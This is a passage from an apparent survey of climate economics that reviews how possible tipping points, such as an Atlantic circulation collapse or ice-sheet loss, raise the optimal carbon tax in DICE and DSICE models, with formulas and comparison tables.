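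Wiskich reaches a compatible result by looking at one period at a time. If the threshold is fixed but unknown, additional warming in a period before the peak makes a crossing more likely in that period but less likely in the next, when the temperature has less far to rise. This brings the catastrophe forward without making it more likely overall. Additional warming at the peak does make it more likely overall, because it exposes the world to temperatures it would otherwise never have reached. A tonne that warms the planet permanently has both effects. If its warming effect is constant and each crossing brings the same loss relative to income, the two effects add up to the rough formula, whatever the date of the peak.

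In DICE, warming arrives slowly, so discounting reduces the extra tax. If all the warming from a tonne came thirty years after its emission, the extra tax would fall from $13 to about $6, given a discount rate of 4.5% a year and a loss that grows by 2% a year along with the economy. If the delay is as short as Dietz and Venmans argue, the extra tax should be closer to $13.

The loss may also arrive slowly. An ice sheet that has passed its threshold could take centuries to melt. In Wiskich's examples, the damage begins fifty years after tipping and takes roughly another fifty to reach full size. At a discount rate of 1.5% a year, this delay reduces the present value of the loss by about two thirds.

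The expected harm from an extra tonne also depends on later policy. The planner can reduce the loss by responding well to a tipping event, so L should be the loss that remains after the best response. If later governments are determined to hold warming at a particular ceiling, an extra tonne emitted today doesn't raise peak warming, and its main cost is that of removing another tonne later. The rough formula would then overstate the risk from the tonne.

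### What the main runs found

The model gives an optimal tax for 2015 of about $10 per tonne of CO2 if the planner ignores tipping points. The strongest feedback tipping point raises it to $13.50, and the strongest carbon-sink tipping point raises it to $14. These figures assume that the world reaches 2015 without having tipped, and that the planner has no special aversion to ambiguity. Hedging against tipping therefore adds up to about $4 per tonne, or 40%, to the near-term tax.

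Technical choices can change the tax by as much as this. Letting the planner adjust policy every year, instead of every ten years as in the original DICE, lowers the 2015 tax by about $4. The yearly steps don't distort the hedge, because Lemoine and Traeger use them both with and without the tipping point.

The risk of a tipping point raises today's emissions cuts even less, in proportion, than it raises the tax. In this version of DICE, the tax is proportional to the abatement rate raised to the power 1.8, and clean technology could fully replace fossil fuels at about $310 per tonne of CO2 in 2015. A tax of $10 removes about 15% of emissions, and a tax of $14 removes about 18%. A planner who accounts for the strongest tipping point in the study would therefore cut emissions by only about three more percentage points in the first years.

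The effect on peak warming is larger. The last column of the table applies the model's uniform prior to each peak, starting from 0.73 °C in 2005.

| Tipping point the planner allows for | Peak warming | Peak CO2, parts per million | Chance of crossing the threshold by the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 °C | 637 | 73% |
| Feedback, weak (sensitivity rises to 4 °C) | 3.0 °C | 592 | 64% |
| Feedback, strong (sensitivity rises to 6 °C) | 2.8 °C | 560 | 58% |
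| Carbon sinks, weak (25% less removal) | 3.2 °C | 617 | 70% |
| Carbon sinks, strong (75% less removal) | 3.0 °C | 588 | 64% |

The largest reduction in peak warming is about 0.5 °C. Without a tipping point, the temperature doesn't peak until 2187, so this reduction reflects more than 150 years of policy. The carbon-sink tipping point has its greatest proportional effect on the tax shortly after 2050, and the feedback tipping point shortly after 2100.

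The feedback tipping point matters more later because it does more damage when there is already a lot of CO2 in the air. If it comes early, the planner can avoid most of the additional warming by stopping CO2 from rising much further, but if it comes late, even drastic cuts can't bring the concentration down quickly. Weakened carbon sinks do damage at any time, because land and oceans may release carbon for a while whatever the planner does. Their effect on the tax is therefore spread more evenly over the century.

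Even the most cautious planner in the table accepts a 58% chance of tipping, even though Lemoine and Traeger describe the tipping points as extreme cases, severe and abrupt. In the model, tipping harms the economy only by causing more warming, which passes through the same smooth damage curve as before. On that curve, the loss is about 2.5% of output at 3 °C and 9% at 6 °C. The additional warming also takes decades to arrive. Under the rough formula, an extra tax of $4 corresponds to a loss of about $30 trillion if warming is immediate, or a little over $60 trillion if it takes thirty years. Both are around 1% of future consumption or less. The small size of the extra tax therefore depends heavily on DICE's assumptions about how much harm a hotter world would do.

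The follow-up study supports this reading. It adds a tipping point that makes damages rise with the cube of warming instead of the square. By itself, this raises the 2015 tax by $2.40 per tonne of CO2, compared with $1.50 for a feedback tipping point and $1.10 for weakened carbon sinks. All three increases are smaller than in the earlier runs, partly because the tipping points are of medium strength and the prior is wider. With all three tipping points possible at once, the tax roughly doubles, from $5.70 to $11. This combined increase is 5% more than the sum of the separate ones, but by 2050 the gap is 30%.

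The starting tax of $5.70 is lower than the earlier $10 partly because Lemoine and Traeger removed an allowance for catastrophes that Nordhaus had built into the ordinary damage curve. That allowance made up about half of all damages at 1 °C of warming. The 2012 runs had kept it, so even a planner who supposedly ignored tipping points was already paying something to avoid them. This makes the 40% figure an imperfect measure of the hedge.

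The follow-up also estimates the cost of starting late. If governments pursue only moderate climate policy until 2050 and then switch to the best one, the loss is $1.9 trillion, provided they respond properly to any tipping event before then. If they instead keep the moderate policy until a tipping event occurs, even if that is after 2050, the loss is $2.7 trillion. It rises to $3.9 trillion if they respond only to the second tipping event.

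### How the results changed between versions

An early version of the paper, *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2011), reported a larger effect, with tipping points that could increase the near-term social cost of carbon by 50%. Its model had four kinds of tipping point and a simpler climate in which temperature didn't lag behind CO2. Weakened carbon sinks had the smallest effect of the four, but in the 2012 working paper they raise the near-term tax slightly more than stronger feedbacks do. Which of the two raises the tax more is therefore less certain than the finding that both raise it.

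The abstract of the 2012 working paper gives the near-term increase as "up to 45%", while the text puts it at around 40%, which matches the rise from $10 to $14. The abstract of Lemoine and Traeger's published article, *Watch Your Step* (2014), gives no near-term percentage and emphasizes the growth of the tax over time, but it keeps the figure of up to 0.5 °C for peak warming. Li, Crépin and Lindahl's 2024 review, *The Economics of Tipping Points*, also emphasizes the growth of the tax, which is faster than that of the economy in the 2014 model.

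The 2014 abstract also omits the working paper's analysis of ambiguity aversion. Lemoine and Traeger published that analysis separately in *Ambiguous tipping points* (2016), where they again distinguish a policy's effect on the chance of tipping from its different effects before and after tipping.

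## When wider uncertainty weakens early action

A possible tipping point raised the carbon tax in all of Lemoine and Traeger's main climate runs. It is a separate question whether governments should cut emissions more now when scientists know less about where a threshold lies. To answer it, economists have to compare two models that both have a threshold, rather than one with a threshold and one without. The planner knows roughly where the threshold is in the first model and has much less idea in the second. A threshold usually raises early abatement, but greater uncertainty about its position can raise or lower abatement, and sometimes does first one and then the other.

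### A limit the planner knows

In 1999, Keller and colleagues used the DICE model to find the best emissions path that avoids a collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation, assuming the threshold for collapse is known. At a climate sensitivity of 3.5 °C, greenhouse gas concentrations on this path level off at about 840 parts per million by 2135. The path requires cutting 59% of emissions in 2125, compared with about 17% when collapse is allowed. The requirement to avoid collapse makes much less difference in the early decades.

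| Case | Abatement rate in 2005 | Abatement rate in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| No ban, sensitivity 3.5 °C | 10.7% | 13.0% |
| Ban, sensitivity 3.0 °C | 9.8% | 12.0% |
| Ban, sensitivity 3.5 °C | 11.5% | 15.5% |
| Ban, sensitivity 3.75 °C | 13.0% | 18.9% |
| Ban, sensitivity 4.0 °C | 14.6% | 22.8% |

These figures understate the early effort, because abatement in DICE can rise as fast as the planner likes. Keller and colleagues cite estimates that it takes around fifty years to put in place the technology for deep cuts, so a government that wants such cuts in 2115 has to start investing long before then.

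They also worked out how bad a collapse would have to be to justify the ban. At a sensitivity of 3.5 °C, a permanent loss of 0.86% of world output would be enough. Nordhaus had earlier modelled a catastrophe that would justify a temperature ceiling as a 60% loss of output at 3.5 °C. The gap arises partly because the cuts that save the circulation also reduce ordinary climate damage, and for most of the first century that benefit is worth more than the circulation itself. Another reason is that a cap on concentrations costs less than a cap on temperature.

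Keller and colleagues roughly estimate the damage at between 0.1% and more than 1% of world output. The break-even figure of 0.86% lies inside that range, so the planner can't be sure the circulation is worth saving.

Averaging the table's rows is a misleading way to estimate how uncertainty about the limit affects abatement, because in each row the planner knows the limit. Lemoine and Rudik warned about this shortcut, which here makes uncertainty appear to justify more caution. Moving the sensitivity from 3.5 °C up to 4 °C adds 7.3 percentage points to abatement in 2035, while moving it down to 3 °C subtracts only 3.5. If the planner thinks 3 °C and 4 °C equally likely, the average of the two policies is 17.4%, which is above the 15.5% for a sensitivity known to be 3.5 °C.

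Under an absolute ban on crossing the limit, a planner who thinks the sensitivity could be 4 °C has to act as though it is. A wider range of possible limits can therefore only tighten policy. But an absolute ban makes no sense if a collapse would cost about 1% of output, because at some point the cuts would cost more than the collapse.

### A limit the planner has to guess

Klaus Keller returned to the problem in 2004 with Benjamin Bolker and David Bradford. This time they combined the circulation threshold with learning and with uncertainty about several quantities, including the CO2 level that triggers a collapse and the damage a collapse would do. In their model, crossing the threshold irreversibly raises the damage function, so the planner can weigh the damage from a collapse against the cost of preventing it.

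Chang (2017), in *Mathematical Programming Tools to Deal with Uncertainty in Climate Economics*, describes how the model handles uncertainty. A computer draws many possible states of the world, each with its own values for the uncertain quantities, and then looks for the single policy that does best on average across all of them:

$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}F(x;\theta_s)$$

Here x is the whole policy path, θₛ is one draw of the uncertain quantities, and F is the resulting welfare. This formulation avoids the averaging shortcut because the planner has to choose one path without knowing which draw is true.

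In this model, significant cuts can be worthwhile even if a collapse would do little damage and the cuts would only delay it. Yet uncertainty about the trigger level and the damage can lower near-term abatement. The two findings are compatible because they use different baselines. In an invented example, the best abatement rate is 10% without a threshold, 20% with a threshold in a known place and 15% with one in an unknown place. Abatement with the unknown threshold is then five points higher than with no threshold and five points lower than with a known one.

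Later papers sometimes repeat only the 2004 study's finding in favour of cuts. *Learning and Climate Feedbacks* (Kelly and Tan, 2013), for example, cites the study as showing that an uncertain threshold, combined with slow learning about climate sensitivity, makes significant near-term abatement optimal. This summary is accurate but incomplete, and a reader who knew the study only from it could easily conclude that the uncertainty itself was the reason for the cuts.

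The method may account for part of the fall in abatement. Chang objects that a planner who commits to a single path can't respond to events, and argues that leaving out learning in this way can seriously weaken the case for early precaution. But the fall doesn't depend on that method, since it also appears in a problem small enough to solve by hand.

### Where to stop

Suppose that each degree of warming up to 4 °C is worth 20, in any unit, and that warming beyond 4 °C is worth nothing. Crossing the threshold costs 60. The threshold is equally likely to be anywhere within s degrees of 2.5 °C, and the planner must choose a final temperature in advance. Within the range where the threshold could lie, the expected value of stopping at T is

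$$20\,T-60\cdot\frac{T-(2.5-s)}{2s}$$

Another degree of warming therefore brings a gain of 20 and an expected loss of 30/s. If s is below 1.5, the expected loss is larger, so the planner should stop warming at 2.5 − s, the last temperature that is certainly safe. If s is above 1.5, the gain is larger, so the planner should let it reach 4 °C.

| Threshold lies within | Expected loss from another degree | Best stopping point | Chance of crossing |
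|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 ± 0.5 °C | 60 | 2.0 °C | 0% |
| 2.5 ± 1.0 °C | 30 | 1.5 °C | 0% |
| 2.5 ± 1.4 °C | 21 | 1.1 °C | 0% |
| 2.5 ± 1.6 °C | 19 | 4.0 °C | 97% |
| 2.5 ± 2.0 °C | 15 | 4.0 °C | 88% |
| 2.5 ± 2.5 °C | 12 | 4.0 °C | 80% |

Precaution rises with uncertainty and then collapses. While the range is narrow, widening it brings the nearest possible threshold closer, and the planner steps back to keep clear of it. But widening it also spreads the same total probability over more degrees, so giving up one degree of warming buys less and less safety. Eventually the planner would have to give up nearly all the warming to be safe, and decides to take the risk instead. (A government that capped the odds of a crossing at, say, 10%, whatever the cost, would keep tightening its policy as the range widened.)

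The collapse is less dramatic than it looks because when s is exactly 1.5, every stopping point from 1 °C to 4 °C has the same expected value, 20. Just above or below that width, the best policy is only slightly better than a completely different one. A planner who slightly misestimates s could choose the wrong extreme and lose almost nothing in expectation, so near the switch the calculation gives little reason for strong confidence in either policy.

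A larger loss from catastrophe prevents the collapse. If crossing the threshold causes a loss of 120 instead of 60, another degree of warming carries an expected loss of at least 24 at every width in the table, and the planner always stops at the edge of the safe range. When the threshold could be anywhere from 0 °C to 5 °C, the planner allows no warming. Wider uncertainty leads the planner to give up on precaution only when the loss is modest compared with the benefit of further warming.

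The jump from one extreme to the other comes from the assumption that every degree of warming is equally valuable. In the earlier example of the range of resting points, the value of further warming falls steadily to zero at 2.6 °C. If the threshold is centred on 2.5 °C, the best stopping point is then 2 °C when the range is ±0.5 °C, falls to a low of about 1.7 °C at ±0.8 °C, and climbs back to 2 °C at ±1.8 °C and 2.1 °C at ±2.5 °C. Precaution still rises and then falls as the range widens, but it changes gradually and never disappears.

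The result also depends on whether the planner commits in advance. Suppose the planner in the stopping problem notices a crossing at once. The planner then continues to 4 °C and collects the remaining gains, because there is nothing left to protect, and this reduces the net loss from crossing. If no crossing has occurred, the best stopping point is 2.5 − s up to s = 0.5 and 1.75 + s/2 after that. The planner is most careful at ±0.5 °C, stopping at 2 °C. The stopping point is back at 2.5 °C at ±1.5 °C and rises to 3 °C at ±2.5 °C. When the planner can respond to a crossing, precaution no longer collapses suddenly, but it starts to weaken at a narrower range of uncertainty.

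A later, more realistic model of the Atlantic circulation gives a similar result. *Global Warming and a Potential Tipping Point in the Atlantic Thermohaline Circulation* couples DICE to a dynamic model of the currents, treats climate sensitivity as uncertain, and allows the planner to be more risk-averse than standard DICE does. The threat of collapse hardly changes near-term policy. At the more likely climate sensitivities, a collapse is far enough away that the planner can learn first and act later. At high and less likely sensitivities, preventing a collapse would cost too much, so the planner lets it happen.

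### A lake that can recover

This pattern can occur even when crossing the threshold is reversible. Brozović and Schlenker (2007), in *Resilience, Uncertainty, and the Role of Economics in Ecosystem Management*, found it in a model of an ecosystem such as a freshwater lake that takes in phosphorus from farms and towns. Above a certain level of pollution, the lake itself starts to release phosphorus, which keeps it murky. If pollution falls far enough, the lake clears again. Each year the manager decides how much new pollution to allow, and random natural inputs also affect whether the lake crosses the threshold.

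If the manager knew for certain which side of the threshold the lake was on, there would be a single target level of pollution. Brozović and Schlenker measure precaution as the amount by which the manager aims below that target. When the random inputs vary equally on both sides of the threshold, their solution implies a reduction of

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{X_c-c}{\sigma}\right)\left[Bkr+2X_c r+r^{2}\right]$$

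Here X_c is the threshold, c is the planned level of pollution before any additional release, σ is the standard deviation of the random inputs that can push the lake over the threshold, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The square bracket reflects the loss from being over the threshold. The terms in the bracket are r, the additional phosphorus; k, the benefit of each unit of pollution allowed; and B, the share of pollution that carries over to the next year.

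Uncertainty enters through φ divided by σ, which is the rate at which more pollution raises the chance of crossing. This plays the same role as the marginal hazard effect in the climate model. Suppose planned pollution is one unit below the threshold. With a σ of 0.25, a little more pollution raises the chance of crossing at a rate of only 0.05 percentage points per unit, because the lake is almost certainly safe anyway. The rate peaks at 24 points when σ is 1, the same size as the gap. It then drops to 13 points when σ is 3 and to 4 when σ is 10, because chance now decides the outcome and the manager's restraint hardly affects it. (In the full model the gap also changes, because the manager responds.)

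Brozović and Schlenker find the same rise and fall when the manager is uncertain where the threshold is. In Tsur and Zemel's work, by contrast, greater uncertainty about the threshold's position always makes the manager more careful. The results differ largely because the models define "more uncertain" differently. In the older models, as Brozović and Schlenker read them, more uncertainty means a higher hazard, so precaution increases. In the lake model, it means a wider spread, which can make crossing the threshold more or less likely depending on the lake's current state.

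The published version, *Optimal management of an ecosystem with an unknown threshold* (2011), suggests that this pattern helps explain why regulators so often give conflicting advice about abatement under uncertainty. Two regulators could agree about the costs and the damage and still disagree about whether poor knowledge is a reason to act or to hold back. The pattern also means that if scientists start out knowing very little, better evidence can justify more precaution, even when it doesn't bring the expected threshold any closer. In the stopping problem with advance commitment, for example, narrowing the range from ±2 °C to ±1 °C lowers the best stopping point from 4 °C to 1.5 °C.

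### A wider range or a more distant threshold

Lemoine and Traeger's runs with different priors seem to show that wider uncertainty weakens policy in a full climate model. In the main runs, which use a uniform prior with an upper bound of 4.27 °C, the strongest tipping points raise the 2015 tax from $10 to about $14 per tonne of CO2. With a bound of 3 °C, the tax reaches $16.50 and warming peaks just above 2.5 °C. As the bound rises towards 9 °C, the tax and peak warming both move back towards their values without a threshold. Lowering the bound affects policy more than raising it does.

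The rough formula for the extra tax gives nearly the same numbers. Reducing the untested range from 3.54 to 2.27 degrees should raise the extra tax from $4 to about $6.20, for a total of a little over $16. With a bound of 9 °C, the untested range is 8.27 degrees and the extra tax is about $1.70.

These runs don't isolate the effect of uncertainty, however. When Lemoine and Traeger raise the upper bound, the range gets wider, but the expected threshold also rises, from 1.9 °C with the lowest bound to 4.9 °C with the highest. A planner who expects the threshold to be three degrees higher has a good reason to relax, even without being less sure where it is. With the highest bound, more than two thirds of the probability lies above 3.33 °C, the peak that the world would reach if there were no tipping point.

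To isolate the effect of uncertainty, economists use a mean-preserving spread, which makes both low and high values more likely while leaving the average unchanged. The results can differ depending on how the spread is made. For example, replacing Lemoine and Traeger's main prior with an exponential one spreads it out and keeps its average of 2.5 °C, but puts more weight on nearby thresholds.

| Prior for the threshold, starting from 0.73 °C | Expected threshold | Chance that the next 0.02 °C crosses it | Chance that it lies above 3.33 °C |
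|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform up to 3 °C | 1.9 °C | 0.88% | 0% |
| Uniform up to 4.27 °C | 2.5 °C | 0.56% | 27% |
| Uniform up to 9 °C | 4.9 °C | 0.24% | 69% |
| Exponential with no upper bound | 2.5 °C | 1.1% | 23% |

Both the uniform prior up to 9 °C and the exponential prior are more spread out than the main one. The wider uniform prior more than halves the danger of the next step, while the exponential prior, which has the same mean as the main one, doubles it. But under the main prior, which is also uniform, each safe step makes the next more dangerous, and this doesn't happen under the exponential prior. Once the world gets safely past 2.5 °C, further steps are less dangerous under the exponential prior than under the main one.

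Chang ran this kind of comparison in a 2013 version of DICE. In the baseline, the planner's beliefs about the threshold form a bell curve centred on 1.9 °C that falls almost to zero at 0.83 °C, the initial warming, and at 3 °C. Chang then replaced this curve with two wider priors that have the same average. One is uniform between 0.83 °C and 3 °C, and the other is a bell curve cut off at 0.83 °C with a tail that runs past 3 °C. Both raise near-term abatement noticeably, most of all in the first years.

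This result and Keller and colleagues' 2004 finding can both hold, although they seem to contradict each other. The world in Chang's model starts at the bottom of the range, where the baseline planner sees almost no immediate danger. Spreading out the prior moves probability towards low thresholds, so the next tenth of a degree carries a 4.6% chance of crossing the threshold under the uniform prior. This is the rising part of the pattern in the stopping problem. If the world had started near 1.9 °C, where the bell curve peaks, the same change would have made the next tenth of a degree less dangerous.

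A prior's average and variance don't fully determine the policy. Chang's two wider priors share both, yet the uniform one leads to about 8% more abatement in the first period, a gap that shrinks to 2% by 2055. Near-term policy also depends on how much of the probability lies in the warming expected over the next few decades, which a range such as "2.5 °C, give or take a degree and a half" doesn't show.

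## How large the increase is in climate-economy models

Lemoine and Traeger's increase of up to 40% in the near-term carbon tax is near the low end of the published range. The high end, a nearly eightfold increase, comes from DSICE, a model that the economists Yongyang Cai, Kenneth Judd and Thomas Lontzek developed, later with the climate scientist Timothy Lenton. Tipping in DSICE destroys output directly, so it does more damage than in Lemoine and Traeger's runs. But some of the largest increases also include a switch to a planner who cares more about the future. With the same planner in both runs, the possibility of tipping raises the tax by 50% to 240% in the main DSICE cases.

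### A hazard taken from experts

DSICE stands for Dynamic Stochastic Integration of Climate and the Economy. It starts from DICE, works in steps of one year, and adds a random event that permanently reduces output. Lontzek, Cai and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastic integrated assessment of climate tipping points calls for strict climate policy*, used it to find the best response to a single tipping event. After tipping, the loss grows steadily from zero to 10% of output over 50 years. Until then, the chance of tipping in any year is

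$$p = 1-\exp\left(-0.0025\,\max(0,\;T-1)\right)$$

where T is warming since 1900 in degrees Celsius. The chance is zero up to 1 °C, about 0.25% a year at 2 °C and 0.5% a year at 3 °C. Lontzek and colleagues describe this hazard as 0.25% a year at 1 °C of warming, the figure in the earlier example of a running hazard. They count from the year 2000, though, so the figure really applies to a world about 2 °C warmer than before industrialisation.

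The hazard comes from a 2009 survey by Kriegler and colleagues, in which 52 experts judged how likely various parts of the climate were to tip by 2200. Lontzek and colleagues used the answers for five of them: the Atlantic circulation, the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Amazon rainforest and the El Niño cycle. For warming of about 3 °C between 2000 and 2200, the experts' probabilities that at least one of the five would tip ranged from 37% to 100%. Lontzek and colleagues lowered the top of that range, took the midpoint of 64%, and calculated the yearly hazard that would produce it. Cooler and hotter paths gave almost the same average hazard per degree, but optimistic and pessimistic readings of the answers gave values from 0.1% to 0.53%.

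With this hazard, the optimal tax in 2005 rises from $36.70 to $55.60 per tonne of carbon, or from $10 to $15 per tonne of CO2. The chance of tipping is 13.5% by 2100 and 48% by 2200. The higher tax delays the expected date of tipping from 2214 to 2234. For a fast and severe event, the tax more than triples. In an even more severe case, with a 30% loss of output, it reaches $76 per tonne of CO2.

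A rough formula gives nearly the same increase for the default case. A tonne of CO2 warms the planet by κ for good, so it raises the hazard in every later year by bκ, where b is the hazard per degree. Let L be the loss if the world tipped today, g the rate at which that loss grows with the economy, r the discount rate and h the current hazard. Then

$$\text{extra tax}\approx\frac{b\,\kappa\,L}{r-g+h}$$

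World output in the model starts at about $56 trillion. If output grows by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4.5%, a permanent 10% loss, phased in over 50 years, costs about $130 trillion. With a current hazard of 0.3% a year, the formula gives an extra tax of about $5 per tonne of CO2, which is close to the full model's result. The match is partly luck, because the formula ignores that warming arrives slowly.

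The extra tax grows by only 0.8% a year, about half as fast as the tax on ordinary damage. The possibility of tipping adds 51% to the tax at the start but 22% by 2100, whereas in Lemoine and Traeger's runs its importance grows over time. Lontzek and colleagues explain the slow growth by comparing the extra tax to an insurance premium. Cutting emissions makes future output less uncertain as well as higher on average, so they argue that the planner should discount tipping losses at a low rate. A simpler reason may be that in DICE each further degree does more ordinary damage than the one before, so the ordinary tax climbs as the world warms, while in DSICE each further degree above 1 °C adds the same amount to the hazard.

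### Losses that money cannot replace

Most of these models treat climate damage as lost output, which a richer society can easily afford. *Environmental tipping points significantly affect the cost−benefit assessment of climate policies* (Cai, Judd and colleagues, 2015) separates market goods from the benefits that nature provides for free, such as the purification of water by forests. It assumes that market goods are a poor replacement for these benefits, so the benefits become more valuable as economic growth makes them relatively scarce. This raises the carbon tax from $37 to $45 per tonne of carbon before the planner considers any tipping point.

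A tipping event that instantly destroys 5% of nature's benefits raises the tax from $45 to $75, an increase of two-thirds. If the event also destroys 5% of market goods, the tax rises to $154, more than three times its starting level.

Both results depend on a high hazard of tipping. It reaches 5% a year at 4 °C, or about 1.7 percentage points per degree above 1 °C. That is nearly seven times the hazard per degree in Lontzek and colleagues' default case. On the paths in the study, the world has a 60% to 66% chance of tipping by 2100. Cai and colleagues present these numbers as illustrative, with little evidence behind them.

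The two-thirds increase also depends on how poorly market goods replace natural ones. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0.5 in the main case. At an elasticity of 1, tipping that harms only nature raises the tax only from $37 to $38, because nature's benefits make up 2% of welfare and the event destroys a twentieth of them. At 0.4, the tax rises from $62 to $342. Cai and colleagues note that little empirical information exists about the right value. The larger increase, from an event that also harms market goods, is less sensitive to this value, and the tax still triples at an elasticity of 1.

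### A planner who cares more about the future

Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2015), in *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks*, report a tax of $189 per tonne of carbon, five times the $38 they get when they ignore tipping. Much of the increase comes from a change in the planner's preferences. The average loss from tipping is 5% of output, half the loss in Lontzek and colleagues' default case, and takes just as long to develop. The hazard is only slightly higher than in that case, at 0.35% a year per degree.

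In DICE, a single number determines both how much the planner dislikes risk and how much the planner dislikes uneven consumption over time. Cai, Judd and Lontzek use Epstein–Zin preferences, which separate the two, as Bauer et al. also do. The planner first replaces the uncertain well-being from next year onwards with M, the certain amount that would be just as good:

$$M_t^{\,1-\gamma}=\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[U_{t+1}^{\,1-\gamma}\right]$$

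Well-being from this year onwards, U, then combines M with this year's consumption, c:

$$U_t^{\,1-1/\psi}=(1-\beta)\,c_t^{\,1-1/\psi}+\beta\,M_t^{\,1-1/\psi}$$

Risk aversion, γ, determines how far below its average the planner values an uncertain future. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution, ψ, measures how willing the planner is to shift consumption between years. When γ equals 1/ψ, a single parameter sets both attitudes, as in DICE.

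A higher ψ lowers the discount rate in a growing economy, because the planner is more willing to give up consumption today for the benefit of richer people later. Without risk, the discount rate is

$$r=\rho+\frac{g}{\psi}$$

where ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts well-being itself and g is now the growth of consumption per person. If ρ is 1.5% and consumption grows by 1.3% a year, the discount rate is 4.1% when ψ is 0.5 and 2.4% when ψ is 1.5. A dollar of harm a century from now then counts as about 2 cents in the first case and 9 cents in the second.

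The $38 tax is for a planner with ψ at 0.5, and the $189 tax is for one with ψ at 1.5. In the same paper, the tax with ψ at 1.5 and no tipping point is $94, so tipping doubles the tax when the planner's preferences stay the same. When Cai, Judd and Lontzek also included uncertain economic growth, tipping roughly doubled the tax, from $61 to $125.

### Five tipping points that affect one another

The nearly eightfold increase comes from *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction* (Cai, Lenton and Lontzek, 2016). Its model gives each of the five tipping points its own hazard, loss and speed. The hazards again start at 1 °C and come from the 2009 survey. The losses are permanent cuts in world output, which Cai, Lenton and Lontzek chose themselves. They call this choice the most debatable part of setting up the model, because so few estimates exist.

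| Tipping point | Experts' average chance by 2200, with 3 °C of warming | Hazard per year, per °C | Years to full loss | Final loss of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic circulation | 22% | 0.06% | 50 | 15% |
| Greenland ice sheet | 52% | 0.19% | 1,500 | 10% |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 34% | 0.10% | 500 | 5% |
| Amazon rainforest | 48% | 0.16% | 50 | 5% |
| El Niño cycle | 19% | 0.05% | 50 | 10% |

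The optimal tax in 2010 rises from $15 to $116 per tonne of CO2. Changing the preferences raises it from $15 to $36, and adding tipping raises it from $36 to $116, a factor of 3.2. With DICE's own preferences, tipping raises the tax from $15 to $28. That is similar to the near-doubling that Lemoine and Traeger found with three tipping points, although Cai, Lenton and Lontzek emphasise how much the two studies' recommendations differ.

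The change of preferences raises the part of the tax that covers tipping about sixfold, from $13 to $80, and the part that covers ordinary damage by a factor of 2.4. The tipping part rises more because a lower discount rate increases the present value of a permanent loss and gives more weight to the distant years in which tipping might begin.

Interactions between the tipping points add only $7 to the initial tax, but they can change the tax a great deal later. Meltwater from Greenland makes a collapse of the Atlantic circulation more likely, so the tax jumps if Greenland tips first. If the Atlantic circulation then collapses, the tax falls sharply because the planner can no longer prevent the worst loss.

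The optimal abatement rate in 2010 is 18% in the original model, 29% with the new preferences and 56% once the planner allows for tipping. Under this last policy, fossil fuel emissions stop by 2050 and warming levels off at about 1.4 °C. No government could have made such a jump in 2010, but DICE lets abatement change instantly. Cai, Lenton and Lontzek acknowledge this, and also that abatement costs less in DICE than in detailed energy models.

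### The estimates in one unit

The table converts the results to dollars per tonne of CO2. Each row compares two runs in which the planner has the same preferences. The taxes apply to 2005 in the first four rows, to 2010 in the next two and to 2015 in the last, so the percentage increases are easier to compare than the dollar amounts.

| Study | Hazard per year, per °C | Loss from tipping | Years to full loss | Risk aversion; ψ | Tax without tipping | Tax with tipping | Increase |
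|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lontzek and colleagues | 0.25% | 10% of output | 50 | 2; 0.5 | $10 | $15 | 51% |
| Cai, Judd and colleagues, nature only | 1.7% | 5% of nature's benefits | 0 | 2; 0.5 | $12 | $20 | 67% |
| Cai, Judd and colleagues, nature and market | 1.7% | 5% of both | 0 | 2; 0.5 | $12 | $42 | 242% |
| Cai, Judd and Lontzek | 0.35% | 5% of output on average | 50 | 10; 1.5 | $26 | $52 | 101% |
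| Cai, Lenton and Lontzek, DICE preferences | 0.05–0.19% for each of five | 5–15% of output each | 50–1,500 | 1.45; 0.69 | $15 | $28 | 87% |
| Cai, Lenton and Lontzek, main case | 0.05–0.19% for each of five | 5–15% of output each | 50–1,500 | 3.07; 1.5 | $36 | $116 | 222% |
| Lemoine and Traeger, strongest case | Fixed threshold, at most 4.27 °C | Through extra warming | Depends on warming | 2; 0.5 | $10 | $14 | 40% |

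These rows differ in several ways at once. Cai, Judd and Lontzek ran 2,430 combinations of assumptions, so their results can be compared one change at a time. For a planner with little risk aversion and a ψ (willingness to shift consumption over time) of 0.5, facing a hazard of 0.25% per degree and a 10% loss that takes five years to develop, tipping adds about $7.60 per tonne of CO2 to the tax. The addition falls to $1.60 if the loss is only 2.5%, and to $2.70 if the loss takes 200 years to develop. It rises to $13 if the hazard is 0.45% per degree, and to $45 if ψ is 1.5. Within the ranges that economists consider plausible, ψ makes more difference than the hazard or the speed of the loss.

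### Valuing a tonne without choosing a path

All the studies in the table look for the best policy. *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* (Dietz, Rising and colleagues, 2021) instead takes future emissions as given and estimates the harm from emitting one more tonne, with and without eight tipping points. Together, the tipping points raise that harm by about 25%, with roughly a one in ten chance that they more than double it. Because the study doesn't calculate a planner's best response, these figures show how much more harm a tonne does on a particular emissions path, but not how much the world should cut emissions in the near term as a hedge.

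Keen and colleagues objected that the study's conclusions and procedures did not make sense. In *Reply to Keen et al* (2022), Dietz, Rising and colleagues wrote that the critics seemed to assume the losses must be larger, but agreed that their own numbers were "probable underestimates" because the study leaves out some tipping points, some of the links between them and some kinds of harm. Both sides therefore think the study probably underestimates the losses, but they disagree about how much. DSICE can't resolve this disagreement because its larger losses are also assumptions.

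### Expected loss and payment for risk

A planner may pay to avoid tipping because the average loss is large, or because an uncertain loss is worse than a certain one of the same average size. Cai, Judd and Lontzek's model runs can separate these motives. When risk aversion is close to zero, the extra tax reflects little more than the expected loss. Raising risk aversion while holding everything else constant shows how much more the planner pays because the loss is uncertain.

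The table does this for a planner with a ψ of 1.5, whose tax without tipping is $26 per tonne of CO2. The final size of the loss is uncertain in all three cases.

| Tipping event | Tax, risk aversion 0.5 | Tax, risk aversion 10 | Tax, risk aversion 20 | Share of the increase due to risk, at risk aversion 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild: average loss 2.5%, over 5 years, hazard 0.25% per °C | $35 | $37 | $39 | 15% |
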